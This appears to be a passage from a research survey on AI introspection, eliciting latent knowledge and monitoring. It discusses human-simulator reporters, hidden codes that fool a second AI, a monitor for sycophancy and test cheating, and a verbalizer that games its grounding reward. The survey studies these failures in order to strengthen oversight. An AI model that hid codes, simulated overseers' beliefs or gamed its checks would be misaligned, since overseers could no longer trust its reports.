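If $T$ has privileged access, meaning information about its own state that an outsider lacks, it should do better than the other model, since both learned from the same evidence. But a difference in ability can also produce a gap. Suppose Qwen scores 80% and Llama 70%, whichever of the two they are describing. Qwen then appears to have a 10-point advantage in describing itself, and Llama a 10-point disadvantage. Averaging the two gives zero, which is correct because neither model describes itself better than it describes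 the other.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison influential. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as an answer's second character. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts about that behaviour. They had no such advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, and for some properties of longer answers they did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. The researchers suspected that the models used self-simulation, working out internally what they would answer and then reporting a property of that answer. Some answers may be too long to simulate this way.

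Self-simulation can produce an own-model advantage without the model reading any earlier state, because the prediction depends on a new run of the model's own computation. This works well enough for predicting what the model will do next, but less well for finding out why it did something earlier.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised a further objection. Two models that differ in training data and architecture may predict each other badly just because they are different. A better outsider would be almost identical to the target. They tested 21 open models without any extra training, including versions of one model that differed only in their random starting weights. For each pair of sentences, they measured the model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned,

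$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2),$$

and then asked the model in words which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its spoken preferences should track its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-twin.

Models' stated preferences on grammar correlated better with the probabilities of similar models than with those of dissimilar ones, but they showed no additional match with the model's own probabilities. That match was slightly lower than expected after controlling for similarity. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result even for random word sequences, which have no correct answer that could make all the models agree. However, the correlations on grammar never exceeded 0.25, even when both measures came from the same model. The stated preferences therefore contained little information about the probabilities, which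 left little room for a self-advantage to show. The results also don't cover models trained to report on themselves.

Training has produced mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues found no own-model advantage in predicting the effects of prompt edits. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve self-prediction in three model families, but their trained Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did. A comparison of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did find an own-model advantage in predicting how often an edit would flip the answer.

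*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports positive evidence from ordinary explanations. In its tests, a predictor used a model's explanation of one answer to guess that model's behaviour on related questions. In every model family tested, the model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But the other models always came from a different family, so the comparison leaves out the nearly identical models that Song and colleagues consider most informative.

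### Training a model to explain its internals

The best results for privileged access come from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. (A different Li and colleagues created PersonaQA.) They trained explainers on three tasks, using existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers. The first was to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in the target's activations. The second was to predict how the target's output would change after an experimenter replaced some of its activations. The third was to predict whether removing a hint, such as "Hint: B", would change the target's answer to a multiple-choice question.

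The table gives results for the first task, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The middle column gives a judge's ratings of descriptions of new features. The last column shows how well descriptions of whole activations predict where those activations occur, as a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
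| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion of the vectors trained from a random start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained conversion of the vectors | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target clearly beats Qwen and the much larger 70B Llama, but not Llama-3-8B, a different model with similar activations. Pre-training the conversion of the target's vectors into a form that the 70B model can read also closes much of the gap. These results suggest that the advantage comes more from a shared internal format than from being the same model, and Li, Guo and colleagues attribute it to the similarity of the activations. The shared format is still a good reason to start from a copy of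 the target when building a practical explainer. The copy also learns from less data, reaching between 71% and 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training features.

The target on the other two tasks was Qwen3-8B. After training, Qwen predicted the exact outcome of replacing activations 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama, and the exact outcome of removing hints 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% and 8.9%. The hint task doesn't take activations as input, so a shared vector format can't explain the large gap there. Self-simulation could, because a copy of Qwen is well suited to working out what Qwen would answer without the hint.

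*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that after a model is trained on labels from its original version, its explanations may match its current behaviour better than the behaviour the labels described. Memorized facts about the original model would not produce this result. The effect depends on labels that mostly agree with the current model. In a controlled version with Qwen3-8B, it appeared when at least 70% of the labels agreed and collapsed at 60%. As with the hints, the explanations may follow the model because it simulates its own current behaviour.

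### Injected concepts

Self-simulation is a less likely explanation when experimenters alter a model's internal state during the run and the prompt contains no trace of the change. Lindsey (2026, first published in 2025) did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average over other words, and added the resulting vector while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to notice the injection before writing the injected word, and also name the concept.

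Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected vector in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors did not make Opus answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push toward agreement. Its correct reports therefore depended on the change to its internal state. However, the unusual vector may be easier to notice than an ordinary thought.

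Even a successful report can contain invented details. Opus described injected concepts as "overly intense" or artificially placed, and the experiment cannot verify those descriptions. When Lindsey injected random vectors, Opus sometimes detected them (9 times in 100 at a higher strength), but the concepts it named followed no visible pattern.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it. The models often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple", and wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than right ones. Such a report combines a real reading ("something has changed") with a simulated answer about what changed.

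A model's denial can be equally misleading. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, even though its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts was present, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits, so the answers still lacked most of that information.

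In Lindsey's most natural test, the experimenter forced an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus's reply and then asked whether Opus had meant to say it. Opus normally called it an accident. If the experimenter had added a "bread" vector to the activations before the word, Opus tended to accept it as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so text inversion cannot explain the difference, and the answer must have depended on the earlier state. However, the vector may have made bread seem relevant to the conversation without creating anything like an intention.

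### An observer trained for oversight

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) uses self-explanation as a monitoring tool. It gives Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The two roles share weights, but the observer's answers stay out of the assistant's context. Training the observer only for accuracy avoids some of the pressure on an assistant to defend what it has just said.

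The first stage of training used 49,900 examples, split evenly between behaviour prediction and hidden traits. In the behaviour-prediction examples, the observer received a user's prompt and predicted a feature of the coming reply, such as its opening words. The answers came from five sampled replies. In the hidden-trait examples, the assistant replied after being instructed to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The experimenters then deleted the instruction and trained the observer to answer questions about the reply. A second stage used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice predictions and on the measured effects of prompt edits, produced with CHIVE. Throughout, further training kept the assistant's ordinary behaviour close to the original.

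The experimenters then tested the observer on sycophancy, wrong answers given under a harmful framing, cheating on coding tasks, false claims about being human or having run code, and estimates that shift when something is at stake.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but in the assistant's role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty, then questioned | 0.864 |
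| GLM-5.3 reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, questioned afterwards | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

These scores come from the probabilities of the possible answers, without written reasoning. When the observer reasoned first, it scored 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822.

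The last two rows test for privileged access. Both outsiders are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and learned from the same data about it, yet they did far worse, and the paper concludes that access to the assistant's internals contributes to the observer's accuracy. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because both trained outsiders also did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no such training and saw only the transcript. They may have been poor monitors for reasons other than lacking access to the internals. On one set of questions, Inkling-Small never put 95% of its probability on the permitted answers, which suggests trouble with the answer format. The outsiders' scores before training would help settle this, as would a test on a model closely related to Qwen.

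In the hidden-trait training examples, the experimenters delete the instruction to talk like a pirate and the model recomputes its activations without it, so the observer never receives the state that produced the reply. These examples can teach the observer to infer the cause of a reply from the text, but not to read it from the original activations. Yet an observer trained only on these examples reached 0.890, so much of the skill may be good transcript monitoring. Sharing weights could still help, because the model may detect that a reply differs from what it would normally have written.

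On a separate test of predicting replies from the prompt, the activation oracle answered 71% of questions correctly and the observer answered 63%. The oracle had trained on very similar questions, so these scores are not a fair comparison of reading activations with self-report. The paper leaves open whether the observer introspects or models the assistant's behaviour. It did not test the observer on models with planted hidden goals, where the transcript would reveal less.

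Observer training also unexpectedly made other methods better at monitoring the retrained assistant. The score for asking the assistant about its behaviour rose from 0.776 to 0.892. An auditor could benefit from this improvement without knowing whether any of the reports are read from the model's computation.

### Controls for a self-report

A tester should first measure how well a constant prediction would do. If a model changes its answer after only 5% of prompt edits, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore score only the improvement over such a predictor.

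The next comparison is with an outside model that sees the same text and has the same training. It should resemble the target as closely as possible, and the tester should check that it can handle the answer format. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on reporting low-level values lack this comparison, so those results don't settle whether the models have privileged access. Even if the target outperforms the outside model, it may be simulating itself. To rule that out, the tester has to alter the target's internal state while keeping the text fixed, and include unaltered runs to count false alarms.

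After one of these interventions, a model that has written a few altered words can infer the change by reading them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calls this leakage and distinguishes it from access, in which one part of the computation reads the state of another. In one of its tests, the question comes before the model has produced any task output, and the two models with calibrated interventions scored exactly at chance.

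The tester should also grade whether a model detects a change separately from whether it identifies the content, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does for injected concepts. Otherwise a model that notices a change but only guesses that the concept is "apple" gets either too much credit or none.

In the addition example, a tester could replace the lookup feature for 6 + 9 with another one, force the written answer to stay 95, and ask the model how it got that answer. An outsider shown only "36 + 59 = 95" would describe the schoolbook method with or without the change. If the model's explanation also stays the same, it doesn't depend on the lookup step.

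## Penalties proposed for reporters and their tests on probes and readout heads

The tests described so far detect a simulator after training has produced it. Penalties try to prevent that outcome by adding a term to the loss that costs a simulator more than a translator. Christiano and colleagues write all the penalties in their 2021 report in the same form,

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda R,$$

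where $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures disagreement with the labels, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With flawless labels, both kinds of reporter have an $L_{\text{answers}}$ of zero, so training prefers whichever has the lower $R$. Christiano and colleagues then look for a case in which that is the simulator. This is again worst-case reasoning, so a defeated penalty might still work on real models.

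In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas. It received 197 proposals, awarded $274,000, and sorted most of the entries by the counterexamples that defeated them.

### Simple, fast and early reporters

The most obvious penalty is on the reporter's complexity, measured for example by the sum of its squared weights. A human simulator has to contain the labeller's entire picture of the world, including every connection between concepts, while a translator only has to encode how each concept appears in the predictor's state. The penalty therefore favours translation when the predictor represents the world roughly as people do.

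But only the translator's size depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. People see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and explain these counts with objects such as "a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally". A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so doubling the number of cells in every object doubles what it must store. A simulator stores the rules for how objects move and collide, and the size of these rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

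A penalty on computation time is meant to favor a translator, which can look up what the predictor has already computed, over a simulator, which has to redo the inference in human terms. The same kind of counterexample applies if the training questions are easy, because human inference then takes a fixed amount of computation, while a translator may have to check a huge number of variables. Very hard questions do not necessarily help, since neither the translator nor the simulator could decode an encrypted message. The training data would need problems that the predictor has solved and that a person could not solve quickly. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising than a complexity penalty but leave open whether such a dataset exists.

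The translator and the simulator also differ in when they can answer. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which rips much later. The predictor computes the theft before it computes what the camera will show. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip, because its answer depends on whether a viewer will notice. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, plus its own. Without the penalty on its own computation, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo everything itself.

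This penalty fails when the viewer's belief becomes predictable before the truth does. For example, a robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond forever, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, a viewer will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will think so can answer "safe" early, and it receives a smaller penalty than the translator.

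### Other predictors and other inputs

A translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. If the predictor kept the diamond's position in different variables, the translator's answers would turn into nonsense, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. Nobody can count all possible predictors, so their algorithm starts from the real one, with parameters $\theta$. It then searches for an alternative $\theta'$ that is as simple as possible while the reporter's answers still look plausible to people:

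$$R = C(\theta) - C(\theta') + \lVert\theta_{\text{reporter}}\rVert^2, \qquad C(\theta) = \text{implausibility of the answers} + \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

A human simulator gives plausible answers even with a very simple predictor, so $C(\theta')$ is small and the penalty is large. The counterexample is a human simulator that also stores a description of the real predictor and outputs nonsense when connected to any other, so it works with exactly one predictor. The description takes little space to store if the predictor is simple to describe, which is possible even for a predictor with an enormous number of variables, such as a physics simulation.

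Comparing a simulator's answers across many inputs can also expose it. Suppose a robber always tries to steal the diamond. People believe there is a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber and an independent 1% chance that the camera is corrupted so that nothing seems to have happened. They don't know that plans that repeatedly access one memory location corrupt the camera 49% of the time.

With such a plan, the diamond appears safe in about 50% of cases. When the footage looks safe, a human simulator considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Across all cases, it reports tampering in about 25%, a successful defence in about 25%, and both in only about 0.25%. If the two reports were independent, it would report both in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1% and both in 0.5%, as independence predicts. (Christiano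 and colleagues print 0.5% for the simulator too, but that is the share among cases that look safe.) Nothing in the world causes the simulator's negative correlation, so a penalty can target it.

A more elaborate bad reporter could hide the correlation. It would start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them to remove any correlations that people would find suspicious. This requires information about where people's predictions go wrong, which could take a lot of computation to extract from the full predictor. But a much smaller model that is only somewhat better than people's own understanding might be enough. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive and think that some consistency check may give translators a large computational advantage.

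### A reporter that uses the state as a random seed

When the footage and actions look the same to a viewer, a human simulator always gives the same answer, but a translator's answer can differ. Some prize entries therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the reporter uses the predictor's state only as a source of randomness. It could work like this:

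1. From the footage and the actions, compute what a viewer would believe, say a 95% chance that the diamond is safe and a 5% chance that someone has stolen it behind a hacked camera.
2. Scramble the predictor's activations into a number $u$ between 0 and 1, in such a way that a tiny change in the activations gives an unrelated number.
3. Pick the world where the diamond is safe if $u$ is below 0.95, and the world with the theft otherwise.
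4. Answer every question as if that world were the real one.

Suppose 1,000 cases produce this footage, and the diamond is really gone in 50 of them. The translator reports 50 thefts, all of them real. The random-seed reporter also reports about 50, but only 2 or 3 of those are real. A reward for unpredictability could measure the answers by their entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

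where $p$ is the share of "stolen" answers. This is 0.29 bits for both reporters. If the diamond is really gone in only 10 of the 1,000 cases, the translator's entropy falls to 0.08 bits while the other reporter's stays at 0.29, so the reward favours the wrong one.

The labels do not rule out this reporter either. Where a person is confident enough to label a case, the viewer's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the random choice almost always matches the label. The reporter's answers in each case are also consistent with one another, because they all describe a single possible world. Testing it on identical-text pairs with known answers would expose it, since it would be right about half the time, but nobody has such answers for the cases that matter.

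### Answers that another system can use

Randomly chosen answers should be of little use to another AI, so the largest group of prizewinning entries trained a second AI on a task that depends on the reporter's answers, most often guessing the predictor's activations. They rewarded the reporter when that AI succeeded. The answers then act as a compressed description of the state, and a translator's answers should be useful because they describe what is really happening.

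A simulator can also make its answers useful by hiding a code in them. It can put the code in its phrasing or in its answers to questions that people can't check, using a convention that the second AI learns. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring answers to fit together. In the remaining counterexample, the simulator hides the code in answers about facts that the evidence leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Whether someone has tampered with the camera is itself such a fact when the footage can't settle it. The Alignment Research Center regarded the counterexample's reliance on such facts as a substantial extra assumption and gave these entries prizes. Natural language autoencoders use a similar training signal, and in 2026 Dingeto found private codes of this general kind, though only in small models trained on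 synthetic stories.

Other winning proposals compress the state before the reporter sees it. A compression model would keep the information needed to answer questions and discard whatever reveals the footage, which a human simulator needs as input. But the compression model could run the human simulator itself and store only the resulting beliefs. This would take less space than supporting translation, because the model could discard everything people wouldn't understand. It is unclear whether any realistic model could do this, since the simplest version has to list every possible world. Roger and colleagues tried a similar but cruder idea on real models. One of their methods for detecting measurement tampering deletes the direction that predicts the sensor readings before training a probe.

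A further proposal makes the predictor rely on the reporter's answers. Partway through a prediction, the reporter describes the current state in human terms, and another AI that reasons in those terms continues from there. The reporter then translates the result back for the predictor to use. This saves the predictor work if the descriptions are honest, but a human simulator gains nothing because it has already done the human reasoning itself. The counterexample is a reporter that describes a fictitious room in which a computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The other AI has to work out the calculation to predict what happens next in the room, so the predictor gets useful work from a description that has almost nothing to do with the vault.

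The table lists the other main proposals.

| Proposal | Why a translator should do better | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize large changes in the answers between similar states | A robber puts up a fake screen ever faster. Once it goes up between two camera frames, only the human simulator's answer jumps. | The predictor may store facts as sentences, so that inserting "not" barely changes the state but reverses the fact. |
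| Let the reporter read only a few activations | A human simulator needs the whole footage, while a translator may need only a few facts about the diamond. | Fewer activations may be enough to settle what a viewer will believe than what is true. |
| Penalize a reporter whose internals help to predict people | A human simulator contains a model of people. | A scrambled simulator does the same inference without exposing anything usable. |
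| Change the state so that one answer changes, rerun the predictor and check the other answers | Altering the real variables should have sensible consequences. | The reporter treats a few activations as a signal. If they change, it simulates a person reasoning about the altered case. |
| Train reporters for gradually stronger predictors and keep each update small | A translator for a simple predictor should need only small updates. | The predictor may start to use a completely new way of predicting, for which adding a human simulator is the smaller update. |

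If they had to handle a powerful AI today, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any one of them reported tampering. When a reporter raises an alarm that a person would not have raised, they expect it to be right more often than the majority. This stops working if training rewards the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing. Some contest entries instead proposed preferring reporters that agree, which would tend to select simulators whenever simulators are easier to learn.

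### Contrast-consistent search

Christiano and colleagues give pseudocode for their penalties but no experiments, and the prize write-up reports none either. The best-known experiments test consistency. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes on consistency alone, without any labels. Such a probe has no label-giver to imitate. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

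1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the subject model and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes the difference between the words themselves.
4. Train a linear probe $p$ that gives each text a probability of being true, using the loss below.

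$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[p(x_i^+) - \big(1-p(x_i^-)\big)\Big]^2 + \min\big\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\big\}^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would avoid this penalty, so the second term pushes the smaller probability toward zero. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

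CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after correcting their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The loss does not specify which side of the probe means "yes", so Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever choice was more accurate on the test set. This favours CCS slightly, because it prevents a score below 50%.

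"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, meant to mislead the models. Most models resisted, but the accuracy of direct answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe had therefore found something other than the model's next answer. This is some evidence of translation, but it comes from a single model, and the activations still contained the text, so the probe could have worked out the answer from that.

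### Other features that satisfy the loss

In their paper, Burns, Ye and colleagues suggested that few features other than truth would be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss permits any yes-or-no property of the questions. Take $h(q)$ to be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and let the probe output

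$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1-h(q).$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A second theorem, which uses a corrected version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, shows that for any probe and any property, one can construct another probe that reports the property and has exactly the same loss as the original. Like the impossibility theorem, these results concern what the training signal permits. They don't show that a linear probe can compute every such property from the activations, or that training would find it.

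Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on three models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They compared contrast-consistent search (CCS) with clustering and with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Neither of these two methods has a consistency loss.

In the simplest experiment, each film-review prompt ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. All the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive. Many CCS probes predicted the random word perfectly, and which ones did so depended only on their random initialization.

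In the next experiment, each prompt also included the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies, but her opinion on each review was random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In a subtler version, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion of the text to be classified, but showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism and classifying all others correctly. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, and the rest gave the right one. The two methods without a consistency loss mostly remained accurate.

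Probes trained on true labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations contained the truth, but the consistency loss did not select it. CCS and principal component analysis also agreed with each other more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This suggests that both find whatever is most prominent in the activations and that the consistency term contributes little.

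It is less clear that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the contrast pairs end in "positive" or "negative", and so does her stated opinion. A probe could succeed by detecting whether the two words match. This explanation doesn't apply to the experiment on companies, but that experiment's result is weaker.

Farquhar and colleagues expect new consistency conditions to fail because people's beliefs, like the truth, are mostly consistent. If a predictor represents what a viewer of the vault would think, that representation satisfies negation, and probably most other logical rules, about as well as the truth does. They attribute to Burns the reply that there will be only a few such features, so researchers can list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They disagree, because predicting internet text benefits from representing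 the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Neither side has counted these features in a real model. Labels alone do not remove the difficulty. In von Klinski and colleagues' 2026 tests, some labelled probes also failed when the speaker was a character with false beliefs.

Better normalization may remove the cruder distractions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS's subtraction removes only the most prominent difference within the pairs, and the next most prominent may not be knowledge. The paper normalizes the activations by cluster. If the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, this should remove the difference between them. Normalizing by cluster would not separate a model's belief from a simulated person's belief when both vary within the same cluster.

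On quirky models, too, the consistency-based methods did worse than every labelled probe.

### The same answer for every paraphrase

EleutherAI, an open research group, has worked on a variant of the consistency loss that also asks for the same answer when only the wording of a statement changes. The simplest such penalty would be

$$R = \big[p(x) - p(x')\big]^2,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are paraphrases. It favours translation over a probe that follows surface wording, such as the number of words, since a paraphrase changes the wording but not the truth.

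The theorems' reasoning implies, however, that any property that depends only on a statement's meaning would still have zero loss. For example, Alice's opinion and a vault viewer's belief stay the same when someone rewords the statement. A property based on a distracting sentence would also have zero loss if that sentence appeared in every version.

Related experiments give little reason for optimism about EleutherAI's variant, though none tests it directly. Burns, Ye and colleagues trained CCS on about nine prompts per dataset, and its accuracy varied about half as much between prompts as the accuracy of direct answers. Stable accuracy doesn't show that CCS found the truth, however, and Farquhar and colleagues found no systematic improvement from using several prompts. In a different setting, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used language models to rephrase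 inputs and penalized models for changing their predictions. This gave no improvement on the datasets tested.

Because the results depend on the prompt, developers also have to choose its wording. Farquhar and colleagues added instructions to answer literally and ignore common myths before questions about popular misconceptions. The unsupervised methods became more accurate on Chinchilla, although the correct answers were the same. The instructions may have made truth more prominent in the activations, but a developer without labels would not know which prompt had done so.

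### A penalty on copying a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also tested a penalty that keeps the labels but discourages a model from copying their errors. Their setup was an analogy to people supervising a model that knows more than they do. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels, which changed both a new readout head and the model underneath. As in the quirky-model experiments, they measured how much of a gap the student recovered, but they used accuracy. The gap runs from the supervisor's accuracy to that of the large model trained on correct labels, so a student that copies the supervisor perfectly, errors included, recovers 0%.

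Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability for "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the weak supervisor's. The confidence loss is

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of the mismatch between a prediction and its target. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer rounded to 1 if it exceeds a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The threshold is set so that half of each batch counts as "yes". The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students during the first fifth of training.

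Suppose the supervisor outputs 0.3, the student outputs 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training moves the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the combined target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student keeps its answer. The arithmetic is the same whether 0.8 was right or wrong. The penalty therefore relies on the student favouring the correct answer before training on the labels changes it.

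On 22 language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, as intended. The loss slightly hurt smaller students, and none of the study's methods worked in every setting. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

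Part of the success may be due to the supervisor's errors being hard to copy. Even without the confidence loss, larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation in a simpler setting, using linear probes on the frozen activations of one model. The supervisor probe used only some of the activation's numbers, so the student probes, which used all of them, could reproduce it exactly. The students barely improved on their supervisor. When the label errors were random instead, and therefore impossible to predict, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

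In the test most relevant to human simulators, the experimenters made copying trivial by appending the supervisor's answer to every prompt in the full language tasks, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" On average, students then recovered 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks. The 4.6% average has a reported uncertainty of 10.8 points, but the loss still helped on several tasks.

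The penalty works when simulation is already difficult, but loses most of its effect when simulation is easy. That is a problem for using it on reporters, because a capable predictor of a world that contains people may represent their beliefs clearly, which would make the label-giver easy to copy. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues list this ease of copying as a major difference between their experiments and the future problem.

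### How far the evidence covers complexity, lateness and speed

In the same study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran preliminary experiments that come closest to testing the complexity penalty. They tried stronger weight decay, which Christiano and colleagues name, along with early stopping, as a way to favour simple reporters. The experiments also included dropout and low-rank updates, which restrict how much training can change each layer. None of these methods improved noticeably on ordinary training, but the researchers did not tune them carefully. They also point out that such restrictions might matter more where a student can easily copy its supervisor.

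Early stopping helped on language tasks, where students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which developers would not have. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest left the result about 10 points lower.

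Another preliminary experiment added random noise to the weak labels. The students copied the supervisor less, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. A penalty can therefore make it harder for a reporter to simulate an answer without getting it to translate what the model knows.

These students had no separate subject model whose state they had to read. For probes on a fixed model, the closest evidence on complexity is Hewitt and Liang's finding that a smaller hidden layer reduces memorization with almost no loss of accuracy. However, memorizing a list of words is much simpler than simulating a person.

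There is better evidence on penalizing late variables. Christiano and colleagues compare their penalty to attaching a reporter at every layer and preferring the earliest. Mallen and colleagues use a similar rule for quirky models, choosing the earliest layer where a probe works nearly as well as at the best layer. The rule worked because probes tended to follow the output at late layers, as they also did in Jayabahu's lying game. In both studies, the alternative to the truth was the model's own upcoming answer, which a model can be expected to settle late. Neither study tested the counterexample, which requires a model that works out what a viewer will believe before it works out what is true.

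Linear probes can't test a penalty on computation time, because they do the same small calculation on every input. A test would need a reporter whose computation time can vary, such as a language model that reads activations and reasons before it answers. It would also need questions for which working out a person's belief takes much more computation than reading the subject model's answer.

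## Training changes tested on explainer models

Unlike a linear probe, an explainer writes sentences, so researchers can reward or punish individual claims. Most attempts to do so date from 2026 and start from natural language autoencoders. Some change the verbalizer's reward, some change what the reconstructor has to predict, and some train the subject model itself.

### Rewards for grounded claims

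A claim in an explanation is grounded if the reconstruction depends on it. Few specific claims in the released explanations are grounded, so an obvious remedy is to reward grounding directly. Dingeto tried this with rejection sampling, which generates several explanations and trains on the best, and with reinforcement learning that gives each clause a grounding score.

Both methods raised the score they were training on, but a separate audit that flipped individual claims showed no improvement at any threshold. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. For example, if three weak clauses are joined into one, altering the combined clause does more damage, even though none of the three claims is more informative. A reward for grounding would also have reinforced private codes, since a code is wording that is grounded but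 false.

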